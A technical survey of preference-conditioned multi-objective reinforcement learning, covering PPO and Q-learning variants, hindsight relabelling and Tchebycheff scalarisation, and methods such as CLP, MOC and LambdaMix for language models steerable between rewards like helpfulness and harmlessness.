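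Training one network for all preference weights takes less computation than training a separate network for each set. In *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity*, Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues (2024) replaced a separate policy and critic for each reward with a single pair conditioned on preferences, partly to reduce the computation needed for training. The shared policy may still do worse on any given set of weights than a policy trained only for that set.

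### Multi-objective PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. Terekhov and Gulcehre adapted it to several rewards, and other researchers now use their version, multi-objective PPO, as a baseline, for example in *PROMO* (2026), on four-legged robots. It first computes a combined advantage for each step *t*:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \frac{\hat Q_{t,i} - V_i(s_t, \mathbf{w})}{\sigma_i}$$

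Here $\hat Q_{t,i}$ is the amount of reward *i* that the policy collected from step *t* onwards, $V_i$ is the critic's prediction of that amount, and $\sigma_i$ is a running estimate of how widely the totals for reward *i* vary. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\sum_t \min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})}.$$

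The ratio $\rho_t$ is the updated policy's probability of taking the action divided by the probability under the policy that gathered the data. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 per cent doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how far a single batch of experience can change the policy. The critic learns at the same time by reducing its squared prediction error, summed over all the rewards.

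Terekhov and Gulcehre divide by $\sigma_i$ because rewards with large numbers would otherwise dominate, but this changes what the preference weights mean. If the first reward varies ten times as much as the second, preference weights of (0.5, 0.5) have the effect of about (0.09, 0.91) on the original rewards. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) study a related algorithm that has no critic in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They show that normalising each reward separately distorts the requested preference by an amount that depends on the policy. If the scales all differ, the distortion is absent only when all the weight is on one reward. Normalising after taking the weighted sum preserves the preference, so it is safer when rewards already share a meaningful unit, as a developer would hope for with people's welfare.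 When the units are arbitrary, the original preference weights had no clear meaning to preserve.

Terekhov and Gulcehre also compared ways of feeding the preference weights **w** into the network. One design gives each reward its own first layer and blends their outputs according to **w**. Another multiplies a processed version of **w** into the network's signals, and a third uses a small extra network to generate the final layer's parameters from **w**. They scored the designs by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. On Minecart, a game about collecting two ores while saving fuel, the blended design did best, scoring 133 against 98 for generated parameters and 84 for multiplication. On a simulated robot arm, multiplication had the highest average, but the ranges overlapped, so these results don't support recommending one design for every task.

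Researchers disagree about when the algorithm should combine the rewards. In the example with advantages of +3 and −2, the weighted parts are 1.8 and −0.8. Their absolute values total 2.6, but they sum to 1, so about 62 per cent of the signal cancels. Ambadkar and colleagues measured cancellation of 60 to 65 per cent in their experiments and regard it as lost information. Their method, D3PO, applies PPO's clipping to each reward's advantage separately and then takes the weighted sum.

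Cancellation alone can't explain a benefit from this change. While the ratio stays within the clipping range, the formula is linear, so both methods produce the same update from the same advantages. They differ once the ratio leaves the range. If an action has become 25 per cent more likely, the standard method stops raising its probability. D3PO drops the positive advantage but keeps the negative one, which lowers the probability again.

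D3PO also penalises the policy for ignoring its setting. For each **w** it draws a nearby **w**′ and adds the penalty

$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_1\Big)^2.$$

The first term measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two settings, and the second is proportional to the distance between the settings. The penalty makes behaviour change with the setting but doesn't specify the direction, which the policy has to learn from the rewards. On a simulated humanoid with two rewards, D3PO reached about twice the hypervolume of the best competing method. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed either the late weighting or the penalty, the humanoid policy collapsed to a single outcome.

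*One Policy, Many Styles* compares combining the raw rewards, the advantages and the clipped terms, and reports less consistent results. The first test trained a humanoid to walk with five adjustable style rewards, such as arm swing and smoothness. Combining the raw rewards gave a hypervolume of 0.316, about three times that of the later stages. It also made each reward respond about twice as strongly to its own preference weight, but changing one weight moved the other rewards about two and a half times as much. In a second simulator, the hypervolume ranking reversed, with 0.238 for raw rewards and 0.298 for advantages. In both simulators, combining at a later stage disturbed the other rewards less. That may matter more than a larger hypervolume to a deployer who wants to help one group without unplanned effects on the rest.

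### Envelope Q-learning

The network that Abels and colleagues introduced in 2018 and the envelope Q-learning that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019 both use Q-learning, an older family of algorithms. The network predicts *Q*(*s*, *a*, **w**), the list of reward totals that follow from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as well as possible for the preference weights **w**. The standard update moves this prediction towards the rewards just received plus the prediction for the best next action, considering only predictions made for the same **w**.

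The envelope update also searches the predictions made for other preference weights. Its target is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\, \mathbf{w}'} \ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}'),$$

where *s*′ is the next situation and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Return to the two groups for whom policy A earns (10, 1) and policy B earns (4, 4). Imagine that the network has discovered A while training on (0.5, 0.5) but still predicts B at (0.4, 0.6). The standard update keeps B at (0.4, 0.6) until exploration under that setting turns up A. The envelope update finds A among the predictions for (0.5, 0.5) and scores it with (0.4, 0.6). The score is 4.6 against 4 for B, so A becomes the target at once. What the settings share is the set of good outcomes found so far, and each setting judges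 those outcomes by its own preference weights.

Yang and colleagues proved that this update leaves the optimal values unchanged and shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge on the optimum from any starting point. But their distance compares only weighted scores. When the first group has a preference weight of 1/3, A and B both score 4, so the distance between them is zero even though the second group gets 1 under A and 4 under B. The proof therefore guarantees the best weighted score but doesn't establish which of the tied outcomes people get. It also assumes an exact search over all preference weights, whereas the practical algorithm uses a neural network and searches a random sample of them.

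Yang and colleagues compared the envelope update with the standard one on several tasks. One was a tree with 64 leaves holding fruits with different amounts of six nutrients, where every leaf is the best choice for some preference weights. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the standard method 0.914 on a coverage measure that reaches 1 when the system finds exactly the right set of solutions. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five rewards, the envelope method's average weighted score was 321 and the standard method's was 163, although results varied widely between runs. The two methods performed almost equally well on a simpler treasure-hunting task, and the envelope method did better on a restaurant-booking dialogue system.

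Terekhov and Gulcehre later found that envelope Q-learning sometimes did well early in training and then collapsed, probably because the network lost what it had learned, so they reported its results from its best point in training. Even so, multi-objective PPO had a higher hypervolume on Minecart (133 against 105), though envelope Q-learning had a higher average weighted score (0.34 against 0.27). Part of the hypervolume difference comes from the evaluation, which let the PPO policies act stochastically and so cover more of the Pareto front.

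### Relabelling past experience

Q-learning can train on stored experience, whereas multi-objective PPO discards its experience after each round. A stored step contains a situation, an action, a list of rewards and the next situation. The preference weights influenced which action the policy chose, but they don't change the rewards or the next situation that followed from it. A step with rewards (3, 1) is worth 2 under weights of (0.5, 0.5) and 1.4 under (0.2, 0.8), and the algorithm can learn from it under both sets of weights without running the task again. Yang and colleagues pair stored steps with new random preference weights for this reason.

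A more ambitious version chooses the new label from the outcome. It borrows from hindsight experience replay, a method for training robots to reach a goal. When a robot aims for one spot and ends up at another, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the second spot. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) apply a similar idea to preferences in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use two rules, one that relabels an episode with preference weights matching the mix of rewards it earned, and another that draws new weights close to the original ones. They added both to an existing method called CAPQL and tested it on six simulated robots with five random seeds each. Hypervolume rose on five of the six, and average weighted score rose on four, including the humanoid, where it went from 323 to 1,613.

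In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) argue that the analogy with goals is unsound. If a robot reaches a place, we know that its actions lead there, but if an episode earns mostly speed and little efficiency, its actions may still have been bad for somebody who wants mostly speed. Their example is a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling treats its brief shuffle as what the user wanted, regardless of what the user asked for.

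A controlled test published in September 2026 combined two learning methods with two ways of drawing preference weights and ran the four resulting algorithms on nine simulated tasks. Most comparisons used 16 random seeds. Relabelling with the achieved mix hurt performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, made no clear difference in 16 and helped in one. The worst loss was about four standard deviations.

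They corrected a separate fault in the usual relabelling rule before counting these results. The rule sets negative totals to zero, so a reward that is always negative, such as a penalty for energy use, can never receive any preference weight. On one task, the apparent harm disappeared after the correction.

Bonin and colleagues call the remaining problem preference coverage collapse, in which the critic keeps training on the narrow range of preferences that match what the policy happened to achieve, and performance on other preferences declines. On the harmed combinations, the policy scored below 90 per cent of the baseline across an average of 69 per cent of the preference range. They note that this measure describes the harm but doesn't independently explain it, because it uses the same outcomes as the overall score. Prediction errors during training support their account. The errors were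 smaller for relabelled steps than for original ones in 34 of the 36 combinations, whereas noisy labels would have made them larger, so the critics had learned the achieved preferences well and the others poorly.

The remedy is to move only part of the way towards the achieved mix:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}$$

With this one change, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered, and the affected share of the preference range fell from 69 to 6 per cent. The combination that had benefited from relabelling improved further, while one that relabelling had not affected got worse.

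These findings are compatible with the gains Shianifar and colleagues reported. On the hopping robot with two rewards, Bonin and colleagues found no harm when they relabelled half of the steps, moderate harm at three quarters and a collapse when they relabelled everything. Shianifar and colleagues relabelled only 30 to 70 per cent of the steps in each training batch, and also drew labels near the original preference. The warning applies to replacing nearly all requested preferences with achieved ones, not to the random relabelling in envelope Q-learning, which spreads training across the whole range of preferences. The experiments cover only two or three rewards, so the effect with a dozen stakeholders is unknown.

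### Giving each setting a single target

Even a perfectly trained policy would jump between outcomes if its target were a weighted sum, because the best outcome itself jumps. In May 2026, Kubo and colleagues changed the target to smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation:

$$u(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - f_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the expected total of reward *i*, and $I_i$ is a reference level at least as high as any policy can achieve, so $I_i - f_i$ is the policy's shortfall on that reward. The exponential makes the largest weighted shortfall matter most. In the limit as the smoothing number τ approaches zero, the formula depends only on that shortfall.

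The groups offered A and B show the effect. If the system follows A with probability *q*, they can expect (4 + 6*q*, 4 − 3*q*). With reference levels of (11, 5) and τ = 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac{7w_1 - w_2 - \ln\!\big(w_2 / 2w_1\big)}{6w_1 + 3w_2},$$

held between 0 and 1.

| Preference weight on group 1 | Best outcome, weighted sum | Best outcome, smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
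| 0.2 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| 0.3 | (4, 4) | (5.92, 3.04) |
| 0.4 | (10, 1) | (7.55, 2.22) |
| 0.5 | (10, 1) | (8.92, 1.54) |
| 0.6 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |

A deployer can now reach the outcomes in between. But the preference weights now mean something different, because they multiply shortfalls from a reference level that the developer chose. Raising group 1's reference level from 11 to 12 moves the outcome at a preference weight of 0.4 from (7.55, 2.22) to (8.13, 1.94), even though the rewards and preference weights stay the same.

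Each setting with all-positive preference weights has only one best outcome. Maximising *u* is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials, which curves upwards in every direction. If two different outcomes tied for the minimum, the outcome halfway between them would have a lower sum. A system that may act at random can achieve that halfway outcome, so a tie is impossible. The best outcome is also on the Pareto front, since raising any reward raises *u*. Conversely, every outcome on the front is the best one for some positive preference weights.

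The best outcome also moves continuously with the setting, provided that every preference weight stays above some minimum δ. A small change in the setting changes the slope of the sum by only a limited amount, and because the sum always curves upwards at some minimum rate, its lowest point can move only a limited distance. The proof's numerical limit on this movement is very loose. In the example with δ = 0.1, it allows the outcome to move by up to about 794,000 times the change in the setting, whereas group 1's reward actually rises by 1.64 as its preference weight goes from 0.3 to 0.4. The theorem therefore rules out jumps but not steep changes. The limit also grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

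To find the best outcome, Kubo and colleagues use mirror descent, which improves a policy in small steps while keeping it close to the previous one. Each round starts by measuring the current policy's expected rewards and calculating how much a small gain in each would raise *u*. Those numbers serve as temporary preference weights in an ordinary weighted-sum problem. At the setting (0.4, 0.6), they favour group 1 by about 6 to 1 if the current policy is B, and group 2 by about 11 to 1 if it is A. Solving each weighted-sum problem completely would send the system back and forth between A and B. The algorithm avoids this by adding a penalty for departing from the current policy $\pi_k$, which leads to the update

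$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{k+1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Actions with high value *Q* become more likely, and a larger α makes the change smaller. After *k* rounds, the gap between the current and best values of *u* is at most a constant divided by *k*. Kubo and colleagues call the algorithm Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration, or CMDPI.

They then built a deep-network version and compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with a fixed set of actions, using eight seeds and 2 million steps per task. CMDPI had the best average rank on hypervolume, at 1.75. A simpler variant without the pull towards the previous policy averaged 3.00, and linear scalarisation came last at 4.25. On average weighted score, CMDPI's rank was 3.12 and the next method's was 3.38, a difference well within the uncertainty. A large advantage on this measure would have been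 surprising, because linear scalarisation directly maximises the weighted sums it uses.

The proofs apply only to tabular problems, which have a finite list of situations and actions, and they assume exact calculations, so they don't cover these deep networks. In Kubo and colleagues' tabular example, with four situations and two actions, CMDPI found points across the front, while linear scalarisation found only its corners. A deep network has to generalise to situations and settings it hasn't seen, and the theory doesn't bound its errors there. The deep version also has to estimate the reference levels from data. On eight further tasks with continuous robot movements, Kubo and colleagues tested only the simpler variant, because the full update was hard to implement stably.

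## Training a language model that takes preference weights as input

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the rewards usually arrive only when the answer is complete. The training loop used for games and robots therefore works for language models too. But a language model has no separate input for a list of numbers, so developers either write the preference weights into the prompt or use them to alter the model's parameters. The experiments below all reward qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, rather than giving each group of people its own reward.

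### In the prompt or in the parameters

The simpler place to put the weights is the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) opens each prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and leaves the model's architecture unchanged. But it is hard for the model to learn from rewards that a few digits at the start should change everything it writes afterwards. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) got better results by repeating each preference weight, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". They settled on five repetitions because adding more did not reliably help.

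The alternative is to store a separate set of parameters for each reward and average the sets before the model answers. With preference weights of (0.8, 0.2), each mixed parameter is 0.8 times its value in the first set plus 0.2 times its value in the second. Changing the preference weights then changes the network directly, so the model doesn't need to have learned to read numbers in a prompt. The extra sets take up memory, and Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that a service whose users all want different settings would have to mix parameters for every query. That objection is weaker for a deployer who chooses one setting for everybody and so only has to mix the parameters once.

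Both mechanisms can carry other kinds of setting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, for example, adapts them to a setting for risk.

### Conditional Language Policy

Conditional Language Policy (CLP) is the framework on which most later work builds, and it covers both places. Wang and colleagues train the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\sum_{i} w_i R_i(x,y) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

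averaged over prompts *x* and random preference weights **w**. Here *y* is the model's answer and $R_i$ is reward *i*. The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from those of the starting model, and α sets its importance. Without it, the model can drift towards odd answers that exploit mistakes in the reward models. Most of the experiments use α = 0.01 and rewards that run from about 0 to 1, so a divergence of 10 costs as much as a tenth of the reward range.

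Each training step uses a batch of 32 prompts and one new draw of **w** from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. When the distribution's concentration parameter is 1, every list of preference weights is equally likely. Below 1, the draws tend to give one reward nearly all the weight, and above 1 they tend to be close to equal weights. The model answers the prompts with **w** as input, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that score better than expected.

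In the parameter version, the model that answers is an average of one set of parameters per reward:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\, \theta^{(i)}$$

All the sets start as copies of the same model. Each update scales a set's gradient (the direction in which the algorithm moves the parameters) in proportion to the set's preference weight. At (0.9, 0.1) the first set's gradient is nine times as large as the second's, and at (1, 0) the second set doesn't change at all. The sets therefore specialise, even though the model nearly always answers with a mixture of them.

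A deployer can also adjust the penalty α at run time. A larger α blends some of the starting model's parameters back into the average, with the share

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha\,(1 - \alpha_{\min})}.$$

The starting model's share of the mixture is 0 at the smallest α used in training and 1 when α = 1. It rises steeply at first. If the smallest α is 0.01, the share is already about half at α = 0.02.

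Wang and colleagues tested three versions that differ in how much of the network they copy for each reward. The full version copies everything, the attention version copies only the attention layers (which combine information from different parts of the text), and the third copies only the last layer. They compared these with a model trained with the same objective that receives its preference weights in the prompt, and with rewarded soups, which merges separately trained models.

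The task was to summarise news articles, mostly with a model of 220 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The three rewards were ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary; a factuality reward, which measures whether the article supports the summary's claims; and a learned score for overall quality. They conflict because the factuality reward favours short summaries and the other two favour longer ones. Wang and colleagues used fixed formulas to put the rewards on a common scale, with raw ranges of −7 to 0 for factuality and −1.6 to 2 for quality. With equal preference weights on those two, 7 raw points of factuality are therefore always worth 3.6 raw points of quality.

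With two rewards, the full version, the attention version and the prompted model mostly dominated the merged models. The full and attention versions also covered a wider range of trade-offs than the prompted model, whose results were clustered together. In a test with all three rewards and 13 settings, merging did best at the three extremes, where it just uses a specialist, and the full version did best at the other ten. The attention version came close with about a fifth of the extra memory.

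One test article gives an example of this bunching. It quotes a radio presenter named Cash, who recalls meeting Kenny Everett. With a preference weight of 0.8 on factuality, the full version wrote safely of "a radio DJ" marking 50 years since his first broadcast. At 0.2, it called him "Kenny Cash" and said his first show was on Radio London, when it was in Canada. The prompted model's sentence was identical at both settings, and the last-layer version's sentence was identical at all three settings tried.

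To check the rewards themselves, Wang and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare summaries of 2,000 articles. They requested concise summaries with one setting and comprehensive ones with another. The attention version's win rate was 16.5 per cent higher than the prompted model's and 9.5 per cent higher than the merged models'. The full version's was 11.6 and 4.9 per cent higher, so copying more of the network did not help here.

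They also varied the conditions of training:

- The full and attention versions responded well to the setting after 10,000 steps. The prompted model needed 60,000 and still covered a narrower range.
- With 60 million parameters, the prompted model collapsed to a single trade-off. With 770 million it spread out much more on one pair of rewards.
- Putting the preference weights in both places at once helped slightly on one pair of rewards and made little difference on the other.
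- The prompted model's range depended on the distribution of training weights, while the full and attention versions were far less sensitive to it.

In another test with a 3-billion-parameter model on a different dataset, the full and attention versions again mostly dominated the alternatives, and the last-layer version collapsed to a small region.

Wang and colleagues also give an example where training at intermediate weights is necessary. A model can give three answers, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two rewards. At equal preference weights, the third answer is best, scoring 0.75 while the others score 0.5. But a model trained only on the first reward learns the first answer, and a model trained only on the second reward learns the second. Blending these two models' answer probabilities can't produce the third answer, because neither model gives it, but a model trained at (0.5,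 0.5) can find it.

### Targets other than a weighted sum

Later methods keep this loop of random preference weights and conditioned answers, but some change the target of the update. Gupta and colleagues put the preference weights in the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, and have the model write two answers. Reward models score both answers without seeing the preference weights, and the answer with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner. The update then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

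$$-\log \sigma\!\left(b \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x')} - b \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x')}\right).$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the winner, $y^{-}$ is the loser, $x'$ is the prompt with its preference weights, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *b* controls how close the model stays to the starting model. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model.

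This loss uses the weighted sum only to determine which answer in a pair is preferred. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal preference weights, the first wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, it wins by 0.84 to 0.43, but the loss treats both results the same way. The model learns to distinguish two weight settings from a pair only if the preferred answer differs between them. Here, the second answer would win with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness.

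Ignoring the margin can also favour a policy with a lower average. For example, a cautious style of answer might always have a weighted sum of 0.55, while a bold style scores 1 on 40 per cent of attempts and 0.5 on the rest. The bold style averages 0.7, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum would favour it. But the cautious style wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so DPO tends to favour it unless the model can predict which bold answers will score 1.

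Gupta and colleagues tested their method on trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, and on writing summaries. It dominated merged reinforcement-learning specialists, prompted reinforcement learning and Rewards-in-Context, which puts target reward scores in the prompt. It did not dominate merged DPO specialists, which reached higher scores on each individual reward. A separate language model that judged 1,000 responses also preferred their method, by margins of 3 to 15 per cent.

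The model still did not always follow the weights in its prompt. On helpfulness and harmlessness, when the training weights were drawn too close to the extremes, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, when they were drawn too close to equal, the model stayed near one trade-off whatever weights it was given. Developers can avoid both failures by tuning the distribution of training weights, but the best distribution differed between the two tasks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that preference weights "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

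Multi-Objective Control (MOC), proposed by He and colleagues, also puts the preference weights in the prompt, but it changes the target more radically by trying to make the list of rewards resemble the list of weights. They illustrate why someone might want this with a fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time and an episode has 200 steps, so the two rewards add up to about 100 however he divides his time. If wood has a preference weight of 0.6, he maximizes the weighted sum by gathering only wood. MOC instead aims for a split of about 60 wood to 40 fish, and in the experiment a single model produced splits close to the requested ones.

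MOC has two objectives. The first is the usual weighted sum. The second is a penalty,

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar R_i - w_i)^2 - \phi\right),$$

where $\bar R_i$ is the average of reward *i* after normalisation and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1 in the language-model experiments. At each update, the algorithm gives the first objective a share *c* and the second a share 1 − *c*. It picks *c* to make the combined update as small as possible, a known technique that yields either a step that improves both objectives or no step at all. While the penalty is active, the training signal for an answer is

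$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\,c\, w_i + (1-c)(w_i - \bar R_i)\,\big]\, \hat A_i,$$

with $\hat A_i$ the answer's advantage on reward *i*, meaning how much better it did than expected. He and colleagues approximate the best *c* from the advantages alone, which keeps the cost close to that of ordinary training. They could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

Unlike a weighted sum, this target can stop the model from being trained to raise a reward. With preference weights of (0.8, 0.2) and normalised rewards of (0.8, 0.9), the mean squared error is 0.245, so the penalty is active. If the model then finds an answer that improves the second reward without lowering the first, the weighted sum pulls towards that answer with strength 0.2 and the penalty pushes away from it with strength 0.7. The algorithm sets *c* to about 0.78, which makes the two cancel, so training does not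 encourage the improvement. He and colleagues stress that higher rewards are not always better in personalisation, and a user who gives humour a low weight may well want little of it. The argument would not transfer to people's welfare, because a low preference weight for a group is no reason to forgo a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

The preference weights also refer to a moving scale, because MOC normalises a raw reward *r* as (*r* − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1, using a running mean and standard deviation. An average reward becomes 1, so the setting (0.8, 0.2) targets a first reward 0.4 standard deviations below the running average and a second reward 1.6 standard deviations below it. Only the tolerance and the weighted-sum objective keep the model from ending up at these below-average rewards.

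The weighted sum seems to have kept quality up in practice. In experiments, He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two pairs of rewards and measured control with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of settings and runs from −1 (all in the wrong order) to 1 (all in the right order). MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs, against 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context, and had the highest hypervolume. It also kept the right order for preference weights not used in training. With three rewards (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), its average tau fell to 0.66, still about twice that of Rewards-in-Context.

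He and colleagues then dropped each objective in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the penalty lowered tau from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. Removing the weighted sum instead lowered tau to 0.02 and hypervolume to 1.9. The penalty thus improved control considerably when combined with the weighted sum, but produced almost none by itself.

### How LambdaMix mixes adapters

In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras return to the parameters and make the extra sets much smaller. The method leaves the base model frozen and adds one low-rank adapter per reward. For a layer with frozen parameters $W_0$, the mixed layer is

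$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \frac{s}{r}\sum_{i} w_i B_i A_i.$$

Adapter *i* consists of two thin matrices, $A_i$ and $B_i$. The rank *r* is their narrow dimension, and *s* is a scaling constant. Karouzos and Aletras use *r* = 8 and *s* = 128. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full copy needs about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of this rank needs 65,536. Every $B_i$ starts at zero, so before training the model behaves like the base model at every setting.

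At each step the algorithm picks preference weights **w**, mixes the adapters accordingly and generates eight answers to each prompt. It scores every answer *k* on every reward and normalises each reward separately within the group of eight:

$$\tilde R_{i,k} = \frac{R_{i,k} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_i \tilde R_{i,k}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward *i* over the eight answers. LambdaMix normalises again across the whole batch, then makes answers with a high $U_k$ more likely and answers with a low $U_k$ less likely. Scoring answers against others to the same prompt is the idea behind group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it removes the need for a critic. LambdaMix keeps a penalty for diverging from the base model.

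The same preference weights thus set both the mixture that generates the answers and the importance of the rewards used to score them. The weights come from only four underlying lists: the two extremes, the equal split and one random draw. They start at (0.5, 0.5) and spread out quickly during training. By update 30 of 500, the list (1, 0) already gives preference weights of about (0.98, 0.02). Because there are only four lists, most of the settings that Karouzos and Aletras later tested lie between the ones the adapters trained on.

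### What normalisation does to the preference weights

As in multi-objective PPO, normalising each reward separately changes what the preference weights mean. In LambdaMix the change differs from prompt to prompt, so the weights no longer describe a fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the eight answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2 in helpfulness and 0.5 in harmlessness. An extra point of helpfulness then adds 0.5/2 = 0.25 to $U_k$, and an extra point of harmlessness adds 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the weights act like (0.2, 0.8) on the raw rewards. On a prompt with the opposite spreads, they act like (0.8, 0.2).

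The spreads also depend on the current model and the setting, because the setting selects the mixture that generates the answers. If the model becomes consistently harmless, its answers differ little in harmlessness, and normalisation magnifies those small differences. If all eight answers score the same on a reward, that reward has no influence on the update, whatever its preference weight. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that the update "need not optimize a fixed weighted sum of raw rewards". In CLP, by contrast, the fixed formulas keep the exchange rate between rewards the same for every prompt and throughout training.

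Karouzos and Aletras also trained LambdaMix without normalisation, so that the preference weights multiply the raw scores. Normalisation gave a higher hypervolume on all four models when the rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness, but it did worse in four of six cases on their other two tasks. Leaving it out where rewards already share a meaningful unit therefore often does not reduce quality.

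### How far LambdaMix responds

Karouzos and Aletras used open Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. The first task was to answer potentially harmful questions, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second was to solve school mathematics problems while obeying two instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The third, given only to the two largest models, was to rewrite online comments to remove clues about the writer, such as age or occupation, while keeping the wording.

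They tested each model at 11 settings, with the first preference weight at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and measured the response in two ways. The span of a reward is the difference between its highest and lowest average across the settings. A reversal is a step between adjacent settings where a reward's preference weight goes up but its average goes down. There are ten steps, so about five reversals would be likely if the setting had no effect and the averages only fluctuated at random. Both measures are needed because a large span can come from large changes in the wrong direction, and a run can have no reversals even when its steps are too small to notice.

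On Qwen3.5-9B, the results for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 |
| Preference weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| Multi-Objective Control | 0.710 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6, 4 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5, 5 |
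| Hierarchical experts | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 |

Panacea inserts the preference weights into a single adapter. HoE, the hierarchical method, trains a separate adapter for each reward, then a router that chooses among them. By these measures, Panacea and MOC were hard to tell apart from models that ignore the weights. LambdaMix moved helpfulness more than six times as far as the prompted model did, nearly always in the right direction. At equal preference weights, it also beat the prompted model on both rewards, scoring 5.59 against 5.38 for helpfulness and 8.49 against 8.16 for harmlessness.

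The comparison is weaker evidence against the older methods than it looks. The prompted model is the prompt version of CLP, which was also the less responsive version in Wang and colleagues' tests. Karouzos and Aletras did not test CLP's parameter version, whose averaging resembles LambdaMix. Prompted models also learn slowly. Wang and colleagues' model had written nearly two million summaries (60,000 batches of 32) before it became steerable, whereas every conditioned model here trained on 32,000 answers. Modern models follow instructions far better, so they may need less training, but part of the gap could come from how quickly the methods learn. Karouzos and Aletras also ran MOC in an adapted form without its critic, which may explain some of the contrast with He and colleagues' near-perfect ordering.

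Using a larger model has not by itself fixed the problems with prompting. Prompting Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than a hundred times larger than Wang and colleagues' main model, raised the harmlessness span to 1.21, but helpfulness had five reversals and accuracy on the mathematics task moved by only 7 percentage points. As LambdaMix's preference weight rose, accuracy on that task rose from 47 to 95 per cent and compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 per cent, with no reversals.

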